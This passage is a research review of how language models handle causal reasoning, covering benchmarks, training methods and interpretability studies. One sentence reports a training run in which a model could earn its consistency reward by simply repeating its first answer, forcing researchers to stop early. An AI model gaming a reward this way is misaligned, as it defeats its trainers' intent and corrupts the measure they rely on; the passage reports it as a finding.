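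The random forest did no better than guessing on deterministic counterfactuals, which are what-if questions about a world without chance. Both reasoning models got more than 93% of them right. The shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues identified can't explain these scores, though there may be other patterns that the random forest's features didn't capture.

The researchers also removed the background, the description of the causal graph, or both from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't using the graph, but it may just mean that the models made sensible assumptions. For example, anyone who saw the coffee question without its opening would still compare 42% with 66%.

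With some or all of the probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although Clarke and colleagues expected them to fall to 50%. A model with ordinary causal knowledge could beat chance without the probabilities, because the stories are about real things and some answers don't depend on the numbers at all. Making the same deletions in the questions with invented words would show how much of the remaining accuracy came from such knowledge.

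Another experiment is harder to reconcile with reasoning by rule. The researchers removed one token at a time from questions they gave to GPT-5.2. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut the model's accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about zero. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time even with no tokens removed. The model seems to have answered these questions without reasoning first. In that mode it got 75% of such questions right, compared with 99% when it could reason.

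Finally, Clarke and colleagues tested models on CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions that use abstract names and are phrased very much like CLadder's. All nine OpenAI model settings they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest scored 79.1%. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a general method for counterfactuals, they should have done much better than chance.

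This result is also rather odd, because the same models had answered about 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly, and GPT-5.5 had no trouble with invented words. CounterBench's prompt required a one-word answer, and a model that always gave the same word would score about 50%. Until someone reruns the test and allows an explanation, it is hard to know whether the models couldn't do the inference or had trouble with the prompt.

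As of October 2026, leading released models that can reason before answering no longer need familiar names to do well on CLadder, but their skill may not carry over to a similar test.

### Wording and story order that point the wrong way

A test can also keep familiar content but make it misleading. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similar questions that have opposite answers. For instance, an increase in umbrella sales doesn't cause traffic jams during the monsoon, but the monsoon does increase both. One question from each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A model that answered each test question the same way as its paired training question would get nearly all of them wrong.

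The one model tested, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, didn't fall into the trap. Before fine-tuning, it got 53%, 61% and 63% right on three kinds of causal structure. After fine-tuning on the answers alone, it got 52%, 64% and 66%. It seems to have learned almost nothing, right or wrong, from the training questions. Training on written-out reasoning steps helped much more. The questions name real things, so a model could also do well just by knowing that umbrellas don't cause traffic jams.

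*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* tested whether models follow the causes stated in a story or assume that events mentioned earlier cause later ones. The researchers had models write about 2,500 short narratives from chains of events, some in reverse order. In one reversed story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which was organised because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated crowd. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order, but on reversed ones it often took the event mentioned first to be the cause, although the text stated otherwise. Chi and colleagues predict this kind of error from next-token training.

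Other stories told events in the normal order but contradicted common sense. In one, a stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which made a woman unusually happy, which improved her thinking. Asked whether the job led to her happiness in this story, GPT-4o tended to give the real-world answer. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor including solved examples fixed either problem. Both problems got worse as the stories got longer.

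Unclear stories aren't a good explanation for these failures. Some of the researchers, who hadn't seen the underlying chains, tried to recover them from 100 of the stories and succeeded 98% of the time.

But GPT-4o could also recover the chains. When the researchers asked it to list all the causal links in a story and read the answers off that list, accuracy was high even for reversed and implausible stories. When they gave the list back to GPT-4o along with the story, the benefit on reversed stories disappeared. The model could evidently extract the right structure, but it didn't use it when the story was also in the prompt. These experiments used models from 2024, so they don't show how newer ones would do.

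### Long documents and open-ended questions

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) used whole academic papers instead of short stories. They took 292 papers that each centred on one causal diagram, removed the diagram and direct references to it, and asked ten models to rebuild it from the text. The diagrams averaged 25 concepts and 37 arrows. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 score, at 0.535, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.510.

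The low scores came mostly from omissions. About 85% of the arrows Claude drew had support in the original diagram or the text, but it recovered only about 31% of the diagram's arrows, weighted by importance. Some of the missing arrows would have been hard for anyone to find, because about 12% of the concepts in the diagrams don't appear in the text and a different analyst might have drawn a different diagram from the same paper. Still, Saklad and colleagues found that the models did poorly even when given the concepts. All the papers are freely available online, so a model could have been trained on the original diagrams' contents, but if any was, it doesn't seem to have helped much.

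Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, broke each response into claims and causal links. Half the score depended on how many of the links the response supported, and half on whether it covered the mechanisms and constraints the researchers had listed for that question. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, at 52.0.

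These scores aren't percentages of correct answers, so a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. A response could also describe a well-supported chain of events that would never happen. Among the weaker responses, between 30% and 39% drifted from the imagined premise in five of the models, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. We would expect some drift if stored facts keep interfering. But for every model, a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect was a more common problem.

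The questions came from public websites, including the *xkcd What If* series and Quora, so answers to them may be in a model's training data. The benchmark therefore tests how well models can explain an imagined world more than whether they can succeed without familiar content.

### What a low score without help can show

People also do worse on unfamiliar content. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to choose the right cards to check a rule about letters and numbers, but many succeed when the rule is about who may drink alcohol. Their failure on the first version isn't usually taken to mean that they have no grasp of logic. Similarly, a model whose score drops when the names are removed may have a rule that it applies unreliably. A drop to chance is stronger evidence that the model lacks the rule, but only if people stay well above chance on the same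 test. The check on the reversed stories provides only a limited comparison with people, and the readers were researchers on the project.

Unusual premises can also be unclear. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates counterfactual questions by supposing that 6 is prime and asking whether it is then divisible by 2. The intended answer is presumably no, but a careful reader could answer yes, because 6 is 2 × 3 whatever we suppose.

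Yu and Zhou limit their conclusion to zero-shot tests, and one of their results supports that limit. With five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 14B got 72% of the intervention questions with placeholders right, compared with 64% on the original names without examples. The examples used ordinary names, so they can't have taught the model what X₁ causes, but they may have taught it to compare the first two numbers. Three of the smaller models did worse on the original questions when given examples.

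In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) split each Corr2Cause problem into a fixed series of smaller questions that followed the steps of PC, the algorithm Jin and colleagues had used to design the dataset. The prompt for each step included the answers to earlier ones. Scores improved for all five models, and the method still worked when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the problem. The models could therefore carry out the steps of a causal procedure when the variables were meaningless letters. But the prompts supplied the procedure, so this doesn't show that the models would have found it themselves.

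Lin and colleagues gave models less help. A model first answered a question, then answered a version with one fact changed, and then undid the change and answered again. If the last answer didn't match the first, the model started over, and it took about four attempts on average to get a match. Small open models solved altered maths and programming problems more accurately this way than when they were asked directly or just shown solved examples. Nobody changed the models' weights or told them which of their answers were right, so they must already have been able to produce the better answers.

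## Whether training can instil causal rules that carry over to new problems

Training can teach a model causal facts without teaching it a rule for combining them. In *CausalBERT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2021) collected cause-effect pairs from the web by searching for phrases such as "virus-caused infection", then trained BERT and similar models to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. One of these models answered 86.4% of COPA's everyday causal questions correctly without training on COPA. Such pairs can teach a model that viruses cause infections, but no number of them would help it with questions about invented things such as blaonges and golonekes. Other researchers have tried to teach rules instead, often using invented names so that the model can't rely on facts it already knows.

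### A network that saw only one rule

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained from scratch a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had 67 million parameters and a vocabulary of 69 tokens, mostly single letters and digits. It had no prior training on ordinary text, so whatever it learned about causes came from the training examples.

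The first rule was transitivity, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. This doesn't always hold for real causes. A heater may warm a pond by two degrees, and heat may kill the fish, but only at temperatures the heater never reaches. The researchers assume a class of causal models without such exceptions, so the answer to each question depends only on whether a path of arrows leads from the first thing to the second. A typical training example is "Mhb causes iqB. iqB causes G. Does G cause iqB?", with the answer "No". They trained the network on about 175,000 of these, all about chains of three to six nodes, to predict only the answer and not the rest of the text.

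In one training set, every arrow pointed forwards. Another had 132,000 forward chains and 42,000 chains in which each arrow had a 50% chance of pointing backwards. The table compares networks trained on each set when tested on new graphs, where guessing would score 0.50. In each cell, the first number is for a network with no explicit information about token positions, and the second is for one with rotary encoding, a common way to supply that information.

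| | Forward chains only | Some arrows flipped | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reversed chains, 6 nodes | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Forward chains, 15 nodes | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Randomly flipped chains, 9 nodes | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Randomly flipped chains, 15 nodes | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Branching graphs, 5 nodes | – / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.95 |
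| Branching graphs, 12 nodes | – / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Names of 8 to 10 characters, 9 nodes | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 1.00 |

In a forward chain, the cause always appears in the text before its effect, so a network can get every question right by checking which name came first. The network trained only on forward chains seems to have learned this shortcut. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on reversed chains, and the network's accuracy there fell far below chance. Chi and colleagues expect this kind of error from models that follow word order. Flipping some of the arrows during training made the shortcut unreliable, so the network had to learn a better method.

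The reversed chains weren't entirely new to that network, though. A three-node chain has only two arrows, so random flipping reverses both a quarter of the time. Vashishtha and colleagues counted about 12,000 fully reversed chains in a similar training set with more flipping, although they write elsewhere that there were none.

Many of the test questions may also need no transitivity. The paper's table of sample questions includes three test questions with the answer "yes", and all three ask about an arrow that the text states outright. Some of the paper's other examples do need the rule, such as whether X1 causes X3 when X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3. Consider a program that answers "yes" only if it finds the exact sentence. In a randomly flipped chain of n nodes, the expected number of cause-effect pairs is

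Σ (n − k) / 2^(k−1),  for k = 1 to n − 1,

where k is the number of steps between cause and effect. The text states n − 1 of these pairs directly. For nine nodes that is 8 out of 14. If half the correct answers are "yes" and the questions cover all such pairs evenly, the program would score 0.79. The networks scored 0.88 and 0.89, so they had learned more than looking up sentences. For 15 nodes the program would score 0.77, which is better than either network.

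No version did well on everything. The rotary network was better on branching graphs but did no better than guessing when the names were long, even with three nodes. GPT-4, with no special training, beat both on nearly every test in the table. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained rough demonstrations of the same rule. This explanation is plausible but untested.

### A rule that is harder to mistake for path-following

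The transitivity questions would work equally well with "is an ancestor of" in place of "causes". The researchers' second rule, d-separation, is more specific to causal graphs. It determines which variables must be independent once we know the values of certain others. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and there are two ways to block a path:

- The path runs through a variable whose value we know, either in a chain (A → B → C) or from a common cause (A ← B → C).
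- The path runs through a collider (A → B ← C), and we know neither the collider's value nor that of anything it affects.

The second condition is less intuitive, because knowing a collider connects its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but either will stop a car from starting. Once we know that the car won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

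One of the training graphs is NS → B → u → P9 ← ZWn. B and ZWn are d-separated if we know nothing else, because P9 is a collider. They are no longer d-separated if we know P9, but they are again if we also know u, because u blocks the chain from B. Since the answer depends on which variables we know, following the arrows is not enough to get it right.

The researchers trained the small network on 175,000 of these questions and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model, on the same kind of data. The chains in the table have randomly flipped arrows.

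| | Chains, 7 nodes | Chains, 14 nodes | Branching, 5 nodes | Branching, 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (rotary) | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Llama, before training | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, after training | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The small network was still right 92% of the time on chains of ten nodes, four nodes longer than those it had trained on. This is good evidence that a network can learn a causal rule from examples, with no pretraining and nothing about causality built into its architecture. But the rule it learned was limited, since its accuracy on branching graphs was close to chance from eight nodes upwards. Llama did better on those graphs after similar training, so pretraining may have helped. But Llama is also about 120 times larger, which could explain the difference by itself.

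*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) supports the first conclusion with a different task. It reports that small networks could learn to infer a hidden common cause in a way that carried over to new contexts, with the caveat that the results don't transfer directly to large models.

Fine-tuned Llama also improved on benchmarks that other researchers wrote. On the d-separation questions in CLEAR, a test of reasoning about causal graphs, its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on yes-or-no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple-choice questions. (The 60% comes from the paper's results table; its introduction gives 30%.) The yes-or-no scores, including GPT-4's 63.33%, are all multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been only 30 questions, in which case Llama answered three more correctly after fine-tuning.

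On Corr2Cause, which tests what a model can infer from a list of correlations, training on transitivity raised the F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, while d-separation raised it only to 0.20. That is odd, because d-separation is the rule that connects correlations to causal graphs. The researchers explain the difference by saying that transitivity helps a model tell direct causes from indirect ones.

### Backdoor adjustment in a made-up world

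Both rules concern only the shape of a graph. Chen and colleagues, whose question about traffic congestion and "appearance" came up earlier, instead trained models to calculate the size of causal effects. Their dataset, CauGym, has seven types of question, including the average effect of a treatment, its effect on those who received it, and the probability that a cause was necessary for an outcome. Software generates random graphs of ten variables and gives the variables sensible names, sensible names with arbitrary relations between them, or nonsense four-letter names.

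In one test question, market demand affects people's stress, both directly and through their health and work-life balance. Talent affects both market demand and the weather, and the weather affects stress. The model has to determine whether low market demand would have made low stress more likely, with work-life balance held low and health held high.

Talent is a confounder here. It opens what Pearl calls a backdoor path, which starts with an arrow into the supposed cause:

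market demand ← talent → weather → stress.

A set of variables Z meets the backdoor criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the cause affects. We can then calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary records:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

The hospital's comparison within hypertension groups was an example of this. In the market question, talent is low for 61.88% of people and high for the other 38.12%. Among those with low talent, the probability of low stress is 0.7671 when demand is low and 0.8770 when it is high. Among those with high talent, the figures are 0.7114 and 0.8610. The effect of low demand is therefore

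0.6188 × (0.7671 − 0.8770) + 0.3812 × (0.7114 − 0.8610) ≈ −0.1250.

Low demand would have made low stress less likely, so the answer is no. The direction is easy to see because it is the same in both groups, but the model must also give the number to four decimal places, which requires the right weights.

### Three ways of training on the same questions

The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and already writes out its reasoning. It first went through a short round of supervised training, known as a cold start. The researchers then compared three approaches, each with about 3,500 questions:

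- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct written solutions.
- In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions to make the good ones more likely.
- In online reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and the software rewards those with the right final answer and format.

An online method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of several attempts, did best. The model trained with it scored 93.5% on CaLM, an existing benchmark that includes the same seven types of question, up from 27.2% before training. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%, and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.0%.

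The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CaLM and three variations. The scores for both kinds of reinforcement learning are averages of two methods, and two of the cold-start scores are calculated from the reported drops.

| | CaLM | Rephrased | Instruction removed | Confounder present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 51.0 | 47.0 | 33.9 | 39.2 |
| Supervised | 70.2 | 62.2 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
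| Offline reinforcement | 54.9 | 48.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| Online reinforcement | 92.8 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 83.7 |

The instruction names the quantity to calculate, such as the "controlled direct effect" of market demand on stress. Without it, the model has to infer from the question which kind of effect to calculate. Removing the instruction lowered the supervised model's score by 31 points and the online models' scores by only three. The supervised model's large drop suggests that it had learned to match the name of a quantity to a type of solution.

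But that robustness depended on details of the training. The GRPO-trained model scored about 91% with the instruction removed, but only 65% without the reward for laying out its reasoning in the required format, and 53% when trained only on questions with meaningful variable names. Like the flipped arrows, the nonsense names seem to have made an easy cue useless.

The researchers also removed two necessary figures from each question and told the model to reply "LACK_CONDITION" if it didn't have enough information. The model trained with GRPO got 86.5% of these right, while the supervised and offline models scored between 54% and 57%. Every question in this set lacks information, so a program that always gave that reply would score 100%. Mixing in complete questions with the same instruction would show whether the model can tell which questions lack information.

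### How much of the improvement was about causes

The starting model's score of 27.2% is a poor measure of its ability, because an answer counted only if it matched the key exactly and was in the required format. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored zero on four of the seven types of question, which looks more like trouble with the answer format or conventions than a complete lack of ability. The cold start alone raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on probabilities of necessity from 1.4% to 78.8%.

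Chen and colleagues also sorted the models' errors on CaLM by type. Some were causal mistakes, such as adjusting for the wrong variables, and others were what they call "unexpected" behaviour, such as repeating the same text. The table gives percentages for five types of question. A direct effect excludes any effect that passes through an intermediate variable, which is called the indirect effect.

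| | Correct after cold start | Unexpected output | Wrong adjustment | Correct after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 70 | 28 | 1 | 98 |
| Controlled direct effect | 53 | 47 | 0 | 99 |
| Natural indirect effect | 41 | 53 | 3 | 93 |
| Natural direct effect | 30 | 14 | 54 | 91 |
| Effect on the treated | 12 | 2 | 62 | 91 |

Across all seven types, unexpected output accounted for 56% of the failures after the cold start, and wrong adjustment for 35%. On controlled direct effects, the model made no recorded causal mistakes. It either answered correctly or produced something irrelevant, so GRPO may mainly have taught it to finish. Natural direct effects are better evidence of causal learning, because wrong adjustments fell from 54% to 8%.

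The large gain on questions about effects on the treated is harder to interpret. As explained earlier, the printed answer to the traffic question has the opposite sign from the one the question's wording implies. The template for these questions suggests that others have the same problem. If so, a model that read them correctly would be marked wrong until it learned the answer key's convention in training.

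DeepSeek-R1, which did the rephrasing, reversed the traffic question. The new question is whether high congestion would have made high appearance less likely, and the answer to that really is yes. This may be one reason DeepSeek-R1's own score rose from 57.0% to 65.2% on the rephrased questions.

The paper also uses the same traffic question as a sample of the training data and as the original version of a rephrased test question. The researchers may have just reused an illustration. Otherwise, some test questions were in the training set.

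### Carrying the training over to other causal tasks

CauGym builds its training questions with CaLM's method, so CaLM tests the model on new questions but not on a new kind of problem. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, and from 80.3% to 80.5% on the easy news questions of CausalProbe. The last result is unsurprising, because backdoor adjustment doesn't help identify what caused an event in the news. The result on CLEAR is more informative about transfer, because CLEAR tests rules about causal graphs.

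Other studies have found that reinforcement learning carries over to new problems better than supervised training, but only under some conditions. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, used short computer programs with a hidden number, r. One program returns r − x if x is at most 15. For larger x, it returns x + r if r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose it returned −4 when x was 10. What would it have returned if x had been 20? The first output means that r was 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120.

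Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions raised small Qwen models' scores on programs like those in the training set, but lowered them on programs with unfamiliar structures, such as loops. Reinforcement learning multiplied accuracy on the code problems by 1.5 to 2. It also helped with counterfactual maths problems written in ordinary English, although all the training problems were code.

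Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found clearer limits when they gave Qwen2.5 models a fully specified graph of ten variables and asked for a probability. Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on questions about association and intervention for models with 7 billion parameters or more, but not for those with 3 billion. Before training, the smallest models worked step by step but rarely reached the correct answer. After training, they mostly gave an answer without calculating it.

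The comparison was somewhat uneven because the supervised models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. On association and intervention, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when reasoning with no extra training than when answering directly after supervised training. On counterfactuals, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training at every model size, and a hint describing the standard method made little difference.

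A small model can improve at causal reasoning if its training problems start out easy enough. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on causal systems written as code with nonsense names, starting with two variables and working up to eight. At each stage the model learned only from its own correct solutions. Its accuracy on new nonsense systems rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.5. On medical systems, which it had never trained on, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5. About half of the gain therefore carried over to the new subject. Astorga and colleagues caution that such transfer doesn't guarantee the model has learned fully general causal mechanisms.

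Rewards can also train a model to do something unintended. Lin and colleagues used their consistency check as a reward during training. In this check, a model changes a fact and then changes it back. The model could see its first answer and earn the reward by repeating it, so the researchers had to stop training early to prevent this.

### Learning a rule or using it more reliably

In online reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for a correct answer only after it has produced one. This makes it likely that much of the gain comes from making existing solutions more frequent. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

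1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will usually look incapable if tested once, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models with their starting versions on maths and physics. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or being right more often. At most 2.1 percentage points came from problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time.

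Neither study included causal problems, but the pattern resembles the errors in CauGym, where much of the improvement came from eliminating irrelevant or repetitive output. The pattern would also explain why results depend so much on the starting model. After GRPO training, three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 51%, 59% and 86% on CaLM.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by strengthening simple steps until a model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. This could happen with backdoor adjustment. A model might already be able to spot a common cause, pick out the right probabilities and take a weighted average, but almost never do all three in one solution. Training that made each step reliable would then give it an effectively new procedure built from steps it already knew.

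Sampling CauGym's starting model many times on each question would help to settle this, provided the prompt explained the answer format and the answer key's conventions. If the model regularly produced correct solutions to the natural direct effect questions, GRPO mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If it almost never did, GRPO probably added something. CauGym's four-decimal answers suit this test because a model is very unlikely to guess one correctly. On a yes-or-no benchmark such as CLadder, 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

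## What has been found inside the networks

Test scores don't show whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the causal information or just fails to express it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes.

Studies of the internals of small networks trained on artificial sequences have given fairly clear results. The evidence on released language models is more limited, and most of it comes from models that had further training after pretraining.

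### The word "causal" in causal attention

In a transformer, each token has its own list of numbers, and a component called attention passes information between tokens. It replaces each token's list with a weighted average,

Z = AV,

where V holds one list per token and the entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j. Each row of A adds up to 1.

Language models use a mechanism called causal self-attention. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) gives the standard definition. Before the model calculates attention weights, a mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight zero. Attention at each position then uses only that token and earlier ones, so the network has no access to the word it is supposed to predict. The mask is the same for every text and contains no information about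 cause and effect.

### Attention as a causal graph over tokens

A more serious claim is that the attention weights themselves describe a causal structure. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, start from a structural causal model in which every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise. If G holds the weights of the arrows, then X = GX + U, which rearranges to

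X = (I − G)⁻¹ U.

This has the same form as Z = AV, so they treat V as the background noise and A as the total effect of each token on every other token, along all paths between them.

Suppose that token 1 affects token 2 with weight 0.5, and token 2 affects token 3 with weight 0.4. The total effect of token 1 on token 3 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the two are correlated although no arrow joins them. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the covariance of tokens 1 and 3 is 0.2. Holding token 2 fixed leaves

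0.2 − (0.5 × 0.5) / 1.25 = 0,

where 1.25 is the variance of token 2. An algorithm like PC would conclude that tokens 1 and 3 have no direct link. Rohekar and colleagues run this kind of test on the last attention layer and get a graph for each input, which they use to explain a model's film recommendations or its judgement of a review's tone.

The proof that the true graph is among those the method allows holds only if a structural causal model over the tokens generated every training sequence and the noise terms of different tokens are uncorrelated. The paper bases the second assumption on the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about the shape of a distribution and gives no reason to expect "heavy" and "rain" to be independent.

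Even if the assumptions held, the graph would describe relations between words. The mask lets information flow only forwards, so in "the school closed because of heavy rain" an arrow could run only from "closed" to "rain". That may be a fair account of how the sentence was written, since a writer who has put "closed because of" is looking for a cause to name, but it reverses the order of events, in which the rain caused the closure. Rohekar and colleagues allow for cases in which the graph has no causal meaning and shows only which tokens are independent given others.

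In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that training a language model resembles the way an experimenter finds causes, by varying one circumstance at a time and seeing what changes. Pietsch thinks that training on text from very many contexts reveals which words make a difference to what follows. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. It also concerns only differences to the next word, and whether these correspond to causes in the world depends on how accurately the text reflects those causes.

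### How training can store a hidden graph

Nichani and colleagues studied a case where the true graph is known. They generated sequences of, for instance, 20 symbols from an alphabet of 10. A hidden graph, the same for every sequence, determined which earlier position each position depended on. The rule for choosing a symbol based on the earlier one changed with each sequence, so B might usually lead to F in one and to C in the next. Each sequence ended in a random symbol, and the network had to predict what would follow it.

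If the last symbol is B, and B also appears at position 2, the useful clue is the symbol at the position that depends on position 2. That could be position 4 or position 17. A single sequence isn't enough to determine which, so the network has to learn it from many.

After training, the first attention layer of a small two-layer network stored the hidden graph, with large weights where the graph had arrows and small ones elsewhere. The second layer used it to find earlier occurrences of the final symbol and check what had followed from them. Nichani and colleagues prove that training produces this solution in a simplified network when each position depends on at most one other. Because information can be lost along a chain but not gained, a position's direct parent is its most informative predecessor, and training strengthens the attention weight between them most. For graphs with several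 parents per position, they give a construction and experiments but do not prove that training produces the solution.

So ordinary training on next-token prediction can encode a dependency graph in the weights without labelled edges. However, the task did not require inferring the direction of those edges. The strength of association between two positions is the same in both directions, and the task guaranteed that the earlier position was the parent.

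Several later papers have the same limit, despite their titles. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that, under standard conditions on the data, the causal graph of a time series can be recovered from how strongly a trained transformer's forecasts respond to each past value. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, extract graphs from models of event sequences, such as vehicle fault logs. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of token sequences if the sequences satisfy the usual causal assumptions and are in temporal order. Causes come before their effects in a fault log, but a sentence can mention either first. These results also don't make causality inherent in the strict sense, because the graph appears in the network only after training.

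### Models trained on board games

Board games fall between artificial sequences and text, because people choose the moves but the rules are exact. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the attention method to two existing models that predict the next move. One was trained on about 132,000 games of Othello and the other on about 2.9 million games of chess, all played to win. Neither had access to the rules or a picture of the board.

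In the Othello example, Black's second move is legal only because Black's first move flipped a particular disc. White's reply in between doesn't depend on that flip. The recovered graph has an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second, but none from Black's first move to White's reply.

In the main experiments, the researchers gave the models sequences of random legal moves, which differ greatly from games that people play to win. They tested whether illegal predictions were more common when the graph was poorly defined, which they measured with a confidence score based on the p-values from the independence tests. If the attention weights reflect a real structure, p-values for independent pairs should be spread evenly, and those for dependent pairs should cluster near zero. The score is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the p-values for independent pairs minus that for dependent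 pairs.

Both models predicted legal moves more often when the score was higher. On 1,000 random Othello sequences, the model's overall accuracy was 95%, with a low of about 88% after 15 moves. The gap in confidence between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. When plain pairwise correlations replaced the full set of tests, the gap was significant only at 20 moves, so the conditional tests seem to detect something that the raw attention weights don't show.

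This is still a correlation. An unfamiliar position might lead a network to produce both blurry attention and bad moves, without either having much to do with causes. The researchers also measured how clear-cut the graphs were, not how often they matched the real dependencies between moves.

A second experiment intervened on the network by switching off some of the eight heads, or parallel parts, in its last attention layer. Switching off the heads with the lowest confidence scores impaired legal play less than switching off those with the highest. The high-scoring heads evidently matter more for legal moves, though heads with sharply focused attention might matter more regardless of what they encode. Rohekar and colleagues place what attention captures on the first of Pearl's levels, association, and add assumptions to infer causes from it.

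### Reading information and showing that the model uses it

The other main way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If a probe can predict whether a sentence describes an increase or a decrease, the activations must contain that information.

A network may not use all the information in its activations. For example, a prompt's activations contain details that have no bearing on the answer, such as whether the prompt began with a capital letter. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) distinguishes information that is present from information the network uses, and describes a standard test for use, called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that should give different answers, copies some activations from one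 run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, those activations help produce the answer.

One can put a number on the change. Let D be how much the network favours "able" over "unable" as its next word. Suppose D is 3 for the original input, −2 for the other input, and −1 for the original after patching. The patch has then produced

(−1 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.8

of the full switch. A value of 0 would mean that the copied activations made no difference.

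### A causal model that researchers could edit

In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) used both methods on a transformer they had trained from scratch on a made-up language. Each text was about one of 59,049 causal systems with four variables. Every possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, so the weights are polarities (a decrease, no effect or an increase).

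Some texts reported noisy measurements after interventions, and others stated the answers to counterfactual questions. For example, suppose V₂ equals V₁ plus a little noise, and we observe V₁ = 2 and V₂ = 2.1. The noise must have been 0.1, so if V₁ had been −1, V₂ would have been −0.9.

For 1,000 of the systems, the network was trained only on measurements. Its counterfactual predictions for these systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with about 2.2 for always guessing the mean. It can't have memorised the answers, so it must have combined what it learned about each system with a method learned from the others.

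The researchers then used probes to locate the weights within the network. Each text identified its system by an arbitrary four-letter code, and in the first layer the probes did no better than the 33% expected from guessing. In the middle and later layers, they identified the arrows' polarities with peak accuracies of 65% to 77%, depending on the arrow. Finally, the researchers altered the activations until a probe's output for one arrow changed from no effect to an increase. In the example they print, the network's answers changed to match the altered system.

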